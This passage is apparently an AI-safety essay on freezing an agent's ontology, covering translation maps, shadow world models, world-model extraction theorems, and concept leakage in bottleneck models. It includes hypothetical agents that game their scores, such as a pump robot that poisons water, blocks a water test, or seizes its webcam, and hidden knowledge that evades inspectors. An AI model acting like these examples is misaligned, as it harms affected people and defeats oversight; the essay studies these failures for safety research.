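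People may already work this way. According to *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, we keep our everyday ontology and values and add rules for using physics formulas in limited circumstances. A radiographer can calculate a dose using nuclear physics and still judge the result by whether the patient gets better, without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. If this is right, a very capable agent can get by with a partial map, as long as it rarely meets cases the map doesn't cover.

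### Damage that scores zero

Suppose the pump robot discovers a sealant that prevents all failures and costs 0.05 a week. The sealant also releases into the town's drinking water a compound that slowly damages people's kidneys, a harm the owner would value at 0.50 a week. The robot's model predicts the damage correctly, but no frozen term covers it. The robot could also service the pump in humid weeks and add a filter that costs 0.05 a week and provides health benefits worth 0.10.

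| Plan | Weekly cost in the frozen terms | Weekly cost to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never service the pump | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Service in humid weeks | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Service in humid weeks and add a filter | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Use the sealant | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The anchored robot uses the sealant. By its own score it has lost nothing, but the owner pays 0.40 a week more than under the best plan. A robot with a fully frozen ontology would have known about neither humidity nor the sealant and would have cost the owner 0.30. Freeing the robot's predictions made the result worse because it had more plans to choose from but no reason to avoid the harmful ones. Even without the sealant, the robot would have rejected the filter, since its score counts only the filter's price.

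If a second sealant worked equally well, harmed nobody and cost 0.051 a week, the robot would still choose the first, damaging people's kidneys to save only 0.001.

The robot does count a new kind of harm if the harm eventually affects something the frozen concepts describe. If the town would close a contaminated pump one week in five, and a closure counts as a failure, the sealant's score worsens from 0.05 to 0.25 and the robot goes back to servicing in humid weeks. But if the town closes the pump only when somebody tests the water, the robot can bring the score back to 0.05 by preventing the test.

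*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a similar case on a larger scale. A company's AI learns a new model of human society that is too complex for any person to understand, but it judges plans by an old concept, profit, which the chief executive has told it to maximize. It counts a harmful act against a plan only if the act's legal consequences would reduce profits, so it will commit the act if it can find a way to avoid those consequences.

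Hibbard contrasts this system with the self-driving cars of the time. People designed most of each car's model, so the model couldn't represent a plan to manipulate anyone. A designer who freezes only the concepts used for judging gives up this protection in exchange for better predictions.

The designer can reduce the problem by freezing terms that describe final outcomes. "People's health" would have covered the kidney damage, even though nobody had heard of the compound. Similarly, when chemists found in the 1970s that certain refrigerants could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, most people had never worried about the ozone layer, but they already worried about skin cancer. Broad terms are harder to translate into, though, because no simple measurement shows whether a town is healthy in the way a meter shows whether a pump is running. The designer therefore has to choose between narrow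 terms that miss many harms and broad terms that depend heavily on the map.

Terms can also be too coarse. In a note on de Blanc's paper, Colthurst (2013) points out that scoring each new state by its old counterpart can make the score jump in steps. Suppose the goal values a reservoir's level in whole meters, the new model represents it in tenths of a meter, and the map between them drops the fraction. Raising the water from 3.9 to 4.0 meters then improves the score, but raising it from 4.0 to 4.9 does nothing. A reply to Colthurst says that de Blanc's map can avoid the jumps because it is probabilistic. It could treat 3.9 meters as 90 percent "4 meters" and 10 percent "3 meters". This works well when value changes gradually between the steps, but the smoothed score still doesn't account for a pipe that overflows at 4.5 meters.

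### Should the translation map be frozen too?

A frozen map may stop working as soon as the agent rebuilds its model. A rule such as "the pump works when variable 7 is on" means nothing in a model without a variable 7. The designer can instead base the map on something that stays the same, such as the readings the agent expects from a flow meter. But then the agent can score well by controlling the meter. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds and builds something that seizes its webcam and shows it such pictures.

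A frozen map can also misclassify a situation without any tampering. If every pump hummed when the designer made the map, humming may be part of how the map identifies a working pump. A new silent pump would then count as broken, and the agent would waste money replacing it.

The agent will also tend to find the map's mistakes, because it searches for plans with high scores. Suppose the map mistakenly gives one plan in a thousand a perfect score. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one and will choose it over any correctly scored plan with a lower score. A better predictive model makes this problem worse if it lets the agent consider more plans.

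In the discussion of *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, one participant makes a similar objection to any agent that optimizes the output of a separate grader. The designer has to make the grader robust against every misleading plan the agent could find, which he considers a "ridiculously hard" problem. He thinks an agent that values diamonds directly would avoid this problem. Another participant thinks somebody will have to work out how to get the benefits of planning safely. The objection applies to the anchored agent because its map and frozen score together act as a grader, even if all the parts are in one program.

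The agent can retrain a learned map as its model changes, for example on silent pumps that people have labeled as working. But changing the map can also change the goal. If each retraining reclassified a different 2 percent of all cases, a fifth of them would have changed after ten rounds. The written goal would still be "keep the pumps working", so an inspector who read only the frozen terms would not see the change.

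It is also unclear how well a learned map works beyond the cases people have labeled. *Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses a learned "reporter" that answers people's questions using the internal states of an AI predictor. One participant asks why such a reporter could not answer the easy questions and a few hard ones even if there were no way to repeat the method to answer ever harder ones. Preferring simple reporters is a common way to stop a learner from fitting accidents in its training data, but the discussion warns that this could rule out an honest translation, which may be complicated when the predictor is very large. The discussion also limits the task to predictors whose intermediate results are close enough to what the translation needs. An agent free to use any concepts may not meet that condition.

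With a learned map, the agent might also influence what it learns. For example, it could show only the cleanest pumps to the people who label its examples. According to Arbital, researchers would need to show two things to rule this out. The first is that the agent has no motive to shape the world so that its goal is interpreted in a particular way. The second is that it treats the boundaries of its goal's concepts as a historical fact that its future actions can't change.

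Hibbard proposes a three-argument utility function for a related problem, in which an agent corrupts the source of its rewards. The function evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the agent scores next year's water supply by the values people hold today, it gains nothing by changing their minds next year. But people today may have no opinion about an undiscovered compound, so the agent would still have to guess how they would extend their concepts to it.

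### Waiting until the old and new values agree

The commenter who proposed anchoring also suggested the automatic filter, which lets the agent adopt a new ontology for its values only when the old and new value judgments agree. Until they do, the agent keeps scoring outcomes in the old terms. After it switches, it no longer has to translate every outcome into those terms, which could save a lot of computation.

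The result depends on which questions the agent uses for the comparison. If it uses only outcomes from before the sealant, when the water was always clean, a new ontology that includes contamination will pass whether it puts the harm at 0, 0.50 or 5, so the comparison doesn't settle the one number that matters. If the agent also compares the two ontologies' scores for the sealant, the old one gives a cost of 0.05, and a new one can match it only by assigning no harm to the contamination, so the variant blocks the correction that the owner would want.

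It should work better for a new ontology that only describes familiar outcomes more efficiently. Such an ontology should give the same answers as the old one, and the agent can check this on any number of old cases.

### When the agent should ask

An agent can hold several possible maps at once and ask people when the maps conflict. Suppose the robot's goal refers to pumps that "supply water", and it is unsure whether contaminated water counts. The sealant costs 0.05 a week if contaminated water counts and 1.05 if it doesn't, because every week with the sealant is then a failure. The robot gives a 10 percent probability to contaminated water not counting. Asking takes four weeks, and in the meantime the robot services the pump in humid weeks.

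| Policy | Expected cost over 100 weeks |
| --- | --- |
| Keep servicing in humid weeks | 20 |
| Average over the readings and use the sealant | 15 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 7 |

Averaging would make the robot use the sealant immediately, with a 10 percent chance that every later week is a failure. If the robot instead abstains and asks, it loses only about 0.5 compared with having the answer from the start, because it has a tolerable plan to follow while it waits and needs the answer only once.

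However, the robot asks only because "supply water" is ambiguous. If its goal referred to pumps that run, the contaminated pump would count as running under every possible map, so the robot would see nothing to ask about and would use the sealant.

A designer could add a rule that the agent must report any large predicted change that no frozen term covers. An anchored agent could follow this rule because its model includes the contamination, while a fully frozen agent could not. But nearly every plan changes many things that nobody cares about, such as the dust on a pump's casing, so the agent needs a measure of size to choose what to report. If it measures changes by weight, it could fail to report a few milligrams of a compound that can damage a kidney.

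### Describing the goal instead of naming it

With Hibbard's model-based utility functions, the designer freezes a description of the goal instead of a list of concepts, and the agent looks for whatever fits that description in its latest model. Hibbard argues that because the agent scores the modeled world instead of its inputs, this prevents self-delusion, in which an agent manipulates its own observations.

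Arbital sketches such a description for diamond. The agent would look for objects made of six smaller parts of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third. Each object would share parts of the first kind with four similar neighbors arranged in a tetrahedron. A program could repeat this search whenever the agent changes its model, without knowing in advance how the model represents carbon.

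The pattern fits a carbon atom with six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, even if the designer never considered isotopes. Without the third kind of particle, the neutron, the pattern would fit every isotope of carbon. A designer who knew nothing about nuclei might write only "things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron", but silicon crystals have the same arrangement, so the agent could make silicon and count it as diamond. A description can survive a change of model better than a name does, but the designer still has to anticipate which features the new model will contain.

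Hibbard argues that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that an AI should learn them statistically instead. His full proposal relies on this learning, so it faces the problems of a learned map.

A commenter on the Arbital entry rejects writing values into a hard-coded ontology, calling it an "obvious dead end" for real values and almost as obviously one for diamonds. The commenter thinks the simplicity of the diamond example tempts people to try it. They argue that the serious proposals define an agent's behavior in terms of what it perceives, and that even an agent that learns a language has to work out from perception how words correspond to an initially unknown world. The Arbital entry itself concludes that designers can't simply write a utility function by hand.

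This objection is persuasive for goals such as keeping a town healthy, which nobody knows how to write down. It is weaker for a pump in a sealed test rig, where the designer can list every outcome that matters. It also doesn't rule out letting an agent learn concepts from people and then freezing them. That agent would not depend on handwritten definitions, but its designers would have to find out what it had learned to know which goal they had frozen.

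## Whether a capable agent must form an unofficial world model

A designer who can read every frozen concept in an agent may still not know what guides it, because the agent may also rely on knowledge that isn't in the official model. A shadow world model is predictive knowledge outside the official model, or hidden in it, that in fact guides the agent. It could be in any of three places:

- inside the official hypotheses, if the frozen vocabulary is rich enough to describe a machine that computes something else;
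- in the policy, the part of the agent that picks actions, if training can shape it separately from the official model;
- in altered meanings of official variables, as when a learned score for "faulty" also rises and falls with the humidity, which is a case of concept leakage.

An agent can form a shadow model without deceiving anyone. Suppose the repair robot's official model has no term for humming, but training has shaped its policy to use repair A on machines that hum and repair B on the rest. The robot then has a shadow model, although its official model still treats all faulty machines alike.

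### Quantum physics in a universe of classical atoms

The diamond-making agent that can consider only classical atoms shows how official hypotheses can contain hidden knowledge. Arbital calls it AIXI-atomic, after AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI should predict extremely well, but nobody knows how to give it the goal of making diamond, because its best program could represent the world in any way and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that representation.

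AIXI-atomic avoids this problem with a frozen ontology. Each of its hypotheses must be a simulation of atoms that obey the physics of about 1900. If the simulations store carbon atoms as objects of type 6, the goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four others, which the agent can count in any future it considers. The designer also fixes a rule that converts simulated light into predictions of what the agent's webcam will show.

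Freezing the agent's world model doesn't keep quantum physics out, because the agent can still attribute quantum experiments to a simulation on a computer made of atoms. By a rough calculation, an agent with unlimited computing power would lose little predictive accuracy this way. AIXI, a theoretical agent of this kind, halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its description. Suppose the computer takes 10,000 extra bits to describe, but the simulation hypothesis assigns each quantum observation twice the probability that the best alternative does. The two hypotheses then have equal weight after 10,000 observations, and from then on the frozen agent predicts about as well as one that can revise its world model. A real agent would also have to simulate the imaginary computer, which would probably take too much time.

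The agent's goal fares much worse, because the official model treats the diamonds in our world as only data in the computer's memory and so leaves them out of the count. Arbital points out that an agent that gives quantum universes zero probability acts exactly like one that believes in them but values all their outcomes equally. An inspector would find the official vocabulary and the definition of diamond unchanged. She would have to decode the program on the imaginary computer to find the quantum physics.

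Arbital considers limiting the agent to more readable hypotheses, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that affect one another over time. A goal could then refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond". But these networks can probably represent any machine with limited memory, so the agent might still use one to simulate some other program. A designer can prevent this by giving the agent a much poorer vocabulary, such as a single failure rate for a pump, but then the agent can't represent humidity either.

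### Reading a model from an agent's choices

An agent's policy could also contain predictive knowledge that its official model lacks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can observe a sufficiently capable agent's choices can work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the current state in full and never chooses at random. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

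The proof relies on either-or goals, in which the agent's first action commits it to one of two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a pump has a 0.3 chance of failing in any week without servicing. We give a robot the goal "either press the red button and then see at most k failures in ten such weeks, or press the green button and then see more than k". We only need to observe which button it presses.

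| k | Chance of at most k failures | Chance of more than k | Better button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

As we raise k, a perfect robot switches to red at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button at k = 2 or k = 3 would leave it with less than nine-tenths of its best chance of success. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

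If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The opening action uses one subgoal, and each attempt at the transition uses two. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at n = 11, which allows five attempts, and 0.07 at n = 101, which allows 50. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as n grows. So even an agent whose success rate is far below the best possible must encode accurate probabilities if it maintains that rate on long enough goals.

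Rare events are a partial exception. If P = 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without learning about an event that happens once in a thousand attempts. Rare events are also probably among the things a designer is most likely to leave out.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices, even if perfect, can't be used to bound the probabilities of different outcomes. The repair robot only needs to know that repair A works more often than repair B, so it would choose A whether the success rates were 60 and 40 percent or 99 and 1 percent.

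They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the method still worked when average performance was good.

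However, each test agent already planned with a model it had learned from its wandering. The extraction method had access only to the agent's choices, not to that model. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's behavior, but not that an agent without a model will develop one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Most real agents can't see everything, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. Random choices reveal less about the environment. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two buttons gets at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the probabilities are, so the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. The bound is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts.

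Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. Each goal can be a choice between only two sequences, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row.

The result for partial observation is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent has no deadline, so after pressing a button it can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it needs knowledge only for the first choice. It may even achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent were rewarded less for succeeding slowly. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may not need to know the true probabilities.

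This caveat matters for frozen agents because a designer will normally state the agent's goals in the frozen vocabulary. The pump robot will never receive a goal about humidity, so the question is whether goals about failures are enough to make it track the weather.

Nayebi (2026) comes closer to answering this in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, which treats predictions as bets and requires the agent to do well only on average. If the odds of a bet are 60 to 40, an agent that achieves 95 percent of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong side at most 15 percent of the time. So if two histories favor different bets by a clear margin, a successful agent's memory must distinguish them.

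For example, suppose each week is either humid or dry, with a 90 percent chance of being the same as the week before, and the robot bets on whether an unserviced pump will fail in the next two weeks. The chance of failure is 61 percent after a week with a failure and 42 percent after a week without one. A robot that remembers last week can bet on a failure in the first case and against one in the second, and be right 59 percent of the time. A robot that assumes a constant failure rate of 0.3 calculates a 51 percent chance, always bets on a failure, and is right only 48 percent of the time.

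The robot has to remember whether the pump failed last week to get the better result, but it doesn't need the concept of humidity. As Nayebi says, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A competent agent may therefore contain only the part of the missing concept that its tasks require, in a form that nobody would recognize as "humidity".

### From competence to a shadow model

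None of these papers discusses frozen ontologies, but their theorems suggest the following argument:

1. Training rewards the agent for its performance in the real environment.
2. An agent that performs well on a broad range of long tasks must have accurate predictive information.
3. The official model lacks some of that information.
4. The agent must therefore have it somewhere else.

The premise about training is false for some designs. Dreamer 4 practiced only inside its frozen model of Minecraft, so rewards could not give its policy any information about the game that was missing from both the model and the original recordings. Designers could train every policy this way to prevent shadow models. But they could weaken the protection by training many versions and keeping whichever does best in the real world, because that choice also rewards real performance.

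The argument also assumes that the agent ends up competent. Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy contains a model, but not that training will produce a competent agent. Freezing the world model may produce a weak agent instead. The pump robot that can't represent humidity may keep paying 0.10 a week more than necessary and have no hidden knowledge of humidity.

If the official model lacks something that the tasks depend on, the theorem implies that the agent either performs worse or has the information in some other form. So if a frozen agent does as well as an unfrozen one, the designer can't conclude from that alone that the frozen concepts were sufficient, because the agent might be relying on a shadow model.

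Feedback can also replace some predictive knowledge. The corridor agent that walks right until it sees the end signal always arrives, without knowing how many cells there are. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior doesn't need internal representations. The theorem by Richens and colleagues counts against this view for agents with a broad range of long goals. If the corridor agent had to pick between "arrive within three moves" and "arrive after more than three", its stopping rule wouldn't help it choose.

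Even if a policy contains a model, the agent may not use it to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy contains the information. A policy could in principle be a table listing the right first action for every either-or goal. We could calculate the pump's failure rate from that table, although the agent never does. The information still guides the agent's behavior, so the table counts as a shadow model, but the agent couldn't use it to work out a new plan.

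Finally, an agent may have nowhere to store information that its official model lacks. Suppose it chooses every action by running a fixed search program on that model, and remembers only its current beliefs in official terms. If those terms are too limited to describe a computer and their meanings stay fixed, the agent cannot store a shadow model. If the official model is wrong about something the agent's tasks depend on, the agent will perform poorly on some of them. This design is the surest way to keep the freeze effective, but it gives up all the capability that revising the model would provide.

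Many current agents don't have to form a shadow model, because their developers build them around a language model that has already learned about humidity, isotopes and much else. If a designer adds a frozen official model to such an agent, the language model's knowledge is already available as a shadow model, and the designer has to stop that knowledge from influencing the agent's choices.

The extraction method might help a designer check for this. The pump robot's official failure rate is 0.3 every week, so if it follows the official model, it will switch buttons at k = 3 whenever we ask about the next ten weeks. If it switches at k = 5 when we ask at the start of a rainy season in which 90 percent of weeks are humid, something other than the official rate must be affecting its choice.

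Richens and colleagues hope that better versions of their method will make agents safer, but the method has practical limits. Even their small environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per goal, a search that halves the range each time needs about six questions for each probability, or 12,000 in total. The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly. The designer must also know which states to ask about, so someone who has never thought of humidity might ask only in dry weather.

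### Networks that formed models nobody gave them

Experiments show that neural networks can form internal models that nobody built into them. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves. The training data included no board or rules, and represented each square as one of 60 words.

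After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the experimenters removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's internal activity. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also changed the internal activity so that the probe classified one disc as the other color. The network's predictions shifted toward the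 moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the board information to predict moves.

A linear probe, which only weighs and adds up the network's activity, was wrong about more than 20 percent of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network, if it represented the board at all, did not do so linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network did represent the board linearly, but encoded discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. An inspector who searches for a shadow model using her own concepts could miss it in the same way.

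Other networks have produced the same finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, on Othello and reported that all of them learned the layout of the board.

*MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes an internal representation of the current state, such as the board, from an explicit model of how states follow one another. Othello networks provide evidence mainly of the first, but an agent that plans also needs some way to predict what its actions will do.

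*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of such prediction. It studies an agent that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in world model. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

The experimenters could use probes of the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent appeared to extend its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the experimenters made it wait five steps before its first move.

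To test whether the plans affected behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered activity in one of the network's three layers to mark the short route as unused and direct the agent toward the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these changes and, for comparison, after random changes of similar size.

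| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Agent's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent was therefore using its predictions to choose actions, which a table of memorized responses would not do. It had also trained extensively, for 250 million steps. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

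Neither the Othello networks nor the Sokoban agent had an official model, so these experiments don't show that an agent would form a shadow model alongside one. An agent with a good official model has less to gain from learning another, since only learning what the official model lacks would improve its results.

A modified version of Sokoban could test this. An experimenter could give an agent a frozen simulator in which all floor squares are alike, then add icy squares to the real game, on which a pushed box slides until it hits something. One copy of the agent's policy would train on results in the real game and another only in the simulator. If the first copy solved the icy levels and a probe could read from its network where the boxes would stop, it would have formed a shadow model. If it kept failing those levels, the experimenter could count the failures as part of the capability cost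 of the freeze.

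## Unofficial information inside official concepts

The official concepts can also contain a shadow world model, if their learned values encode more information than their names suggest. Researchers have measured such extra information in concept bottleneck models, the closest tested analogue of an agent with an official ontology. These are neural networks with two stages. The first stage takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". The second stage names the species from those scores alone. A person who spots a wrong score can correct it and run the second stage again.

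These models are classifiers, not agents. They don't plan, and their mistakes don't affect their later inputs. But like a frozen agent, they make every decision through a list of concepts that a designer chose.

### Two scores for one concept

Suppose we build a concept bottleneck model for the repair robot, with "faulty" as the only official concept. The robot sees only faulty machines, 60 percent of which have fault A, as before. The first stage learns to give machines with fault A a score of 0.91 and machines with fault B a score of 0.93. An inspector would correctly read both scores as "almost certainly faulty". But the second stage learns to choose repair A for scores below 0.92 and repair B for scores above it, so the robot fixes every machine.

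Concept leakage occurs when a concept's learned value carries information beyond what the concept is meant to represent. The table shows the effect of removing that information.

| What the second stage receives | Repairs that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| The scores 0.91 and 0.93 | 100% |
| Both scores rounded to 1, after retraining | 60% |
| Both scores corrected to 1 by a person, without retraining | 40% |

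In the last row, the person has given the model only true information, since the machines are certainly faulty. But 1 is above 0.92, so the robot now always chooses repair B and does worse than a robot with no leakage.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Designers often train both stages together to reduce a weighted sum of the concept error and the final-answer error. By the usual measure of error, lowering a score from 0.93 to 0.91 adds about 0.02 to the concept error, while knowing which fault a machine has can reduce the repair error by up to 0.67. A smaller gap between the scores would add even less to the concept error.

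One way to measure leakage uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ its learned score and Y the right answer, the concept leaks when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

For the robot, the true concept is the same for every machine, so it carries no information about the right repair. The score carries 0.97 bits, which is all the information needed to identify the repair. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) divides the difference between these two amounts by the total uncertainty about the answer, then averages over the concepts to get a number from 0 to 1. The robot would get a 1. The paper also measures leakage between concepts, which occurs when one concept's score reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true value would.

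*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a second measure of leakage, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. The robot exceeds that limit by 40 percentage points. The measure makes an exception for models with a side channel, extra units that carry information past the official concepts, because these models can legitimately exceed the limit. It can miss leakage in a model that gets many concepts wrong and so stays below the limit.

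A model can have a low leakage score even when the official concepts don't guide its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept values scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

Checking how accurately a model predicts its concepts doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of colored shapes, and both got every concept and every final answer right. When each model's second stage was given the true values of all the concepts, one model still got every answer right, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33 percent. The concepts were complete for this task, so a model can leak even when it has no missing concept to make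 up for.

### What makes concepts leak

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the study of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image influenced each concept's score, and showed that a model can predict a concept accurately even when it relies on features that don't belong to that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the second stage can use them to learn about other concepts or the final answer.

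Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the word "bottleneck" is misleading. The usual training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. In the worst case, the part of the network assigned to one concept could encode the entire input. They propose penalizing any variation in a concept's learned value that the true concept doesn't explain, which would push the robot's 0.91 and 0.93 closer together.

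Parisini and colleagues tested the main causes of leakage on three artificial datasets and two real ones. One real dataset has photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and the other has images of skin lesions with 18. A second stage trained on the full lists of true concepts was almost always right. When the researchers kept only 22 of the bird concepts and 10 of the skin concepts, the best accuracy from true concepts fell to about 84 percent on both datasets. Models trained on the shortened lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons.

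When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, models with shortened concept lists were about as accurate as those with full lists. Leakage made up for nearly all the capability they would have lost without the missing concepts. Putting more weight on the concepts reduced both leakage and accuracy. But leakage never fell to zero, and a very high weight sometimes increased it again.

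Leakage also depends on the form of the scores. Models with scores between 0 and 1 leaked less than models with unbounded scores, which have more room for extra information. Even two scores between 0 and 1, with two decimal places each, have 10,000 possible combinations, far more than a model needs to encode one of 200 species. Models with only yes-or-no values did not measurably leak, but Parisini and colleagues had also trained these models' two stages separately, so the final answer could not influence the concepts.

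Sequential training, in which designers finish the first stage before training the second on its scores, is not enough to prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that such models leak about as much as jointly trained ones. The final answer has no influence on the scores, but the second stage can learn to use any accidental differences in them. A designer who freezes an agent's concepts and then trains its policy on their learned values could run into the same problem.

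Concepts can also leak because the second stage is too simple. Parisini and colleagues gave some models a second stage that could only add up weighted concept scores, and changed the tasks so that the right answer depended on combinations of concepts. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, because the first stage had to do some of the combining. Freezing an agent's laws in too simple a form might therefore change what its concepts mean, even if the list of concepts is complete.

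### The accuracy lost by blocking leakage

The clearest comparison comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, who trained two models using 22 concepts from the bird dataset. One had separate stages, which keeps leakage to a minimum, and the other had a side channel of 500 unnamed units. The first identified the species correctly in 47.6 percent of the photographs and the second in 73.3 percent, so blocking leakage lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

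Missing concepts explain only part of that loss. Parisini and colleagues reached 84 percent accuracy using the true values of 22 bird concepts, although the two papers may not have used the same 22. If the lists were similar, the model with separate stages probably did badly largely because it misidentified the concepts in the photographs. The side channel can make up for those errors as well as for gaps in the list. To measure how much capability an agent loses with a frozen ontology, a designer should therefore also test how well the agent would do if it recognized every official concept correctly.

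Reducing leakage doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that penalizing unnecessary information in the concepts greatly reduced leakage and raised accuracy on three image datasets and with six kinds of model. This is least surprising when the list of concepts is complete. The full bird list determines the species, so extra information in the scores is unnecessary and may just be noise. When a list is incomplete, a penalty can help the model use the information in the concepts, but it can't supply the missing information.

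Parisini and colleagues advise designers to check first how well the true concepts predict the answer. If those concepts predict it badly and no others are available, the designer should conclude that the task doesn't suit this kind of model.

### Is some leakage harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this advice would rule out most practical uses, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. He proposes allowing leakage but controlling it. He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means the extra information covers everything useful in the input that the official concepts leave out. Localization means the useful information about each concept stays in the part of the network that a person changes when correcting that concept.

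To encourage this, he added a training exercise in which the true values replaced all the concept scores and the model still had to answer correctly. The bird model with the 500-unit side channel was trained this way, and its accuracy improved further when people's labels replaced its own concept scores. He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those in the model with separate stages, compared with 2.0 without the exercise. Two copies of the model with separate stages, trained from different random starts, agreed on 4.5.

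This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way. But the other inputs may still matter, since hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point accuracy gain suggests that they often do. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then only partly explain the answer, but argues that a partial explanation is still useful. I think he is right about a bird classifier. In a frozen agent, though, such a side channel would be a shadow world model and would defeat the purpose of inspection.

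Four months later he co-authored a paper that found a gap in his argument. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily great harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as we like.

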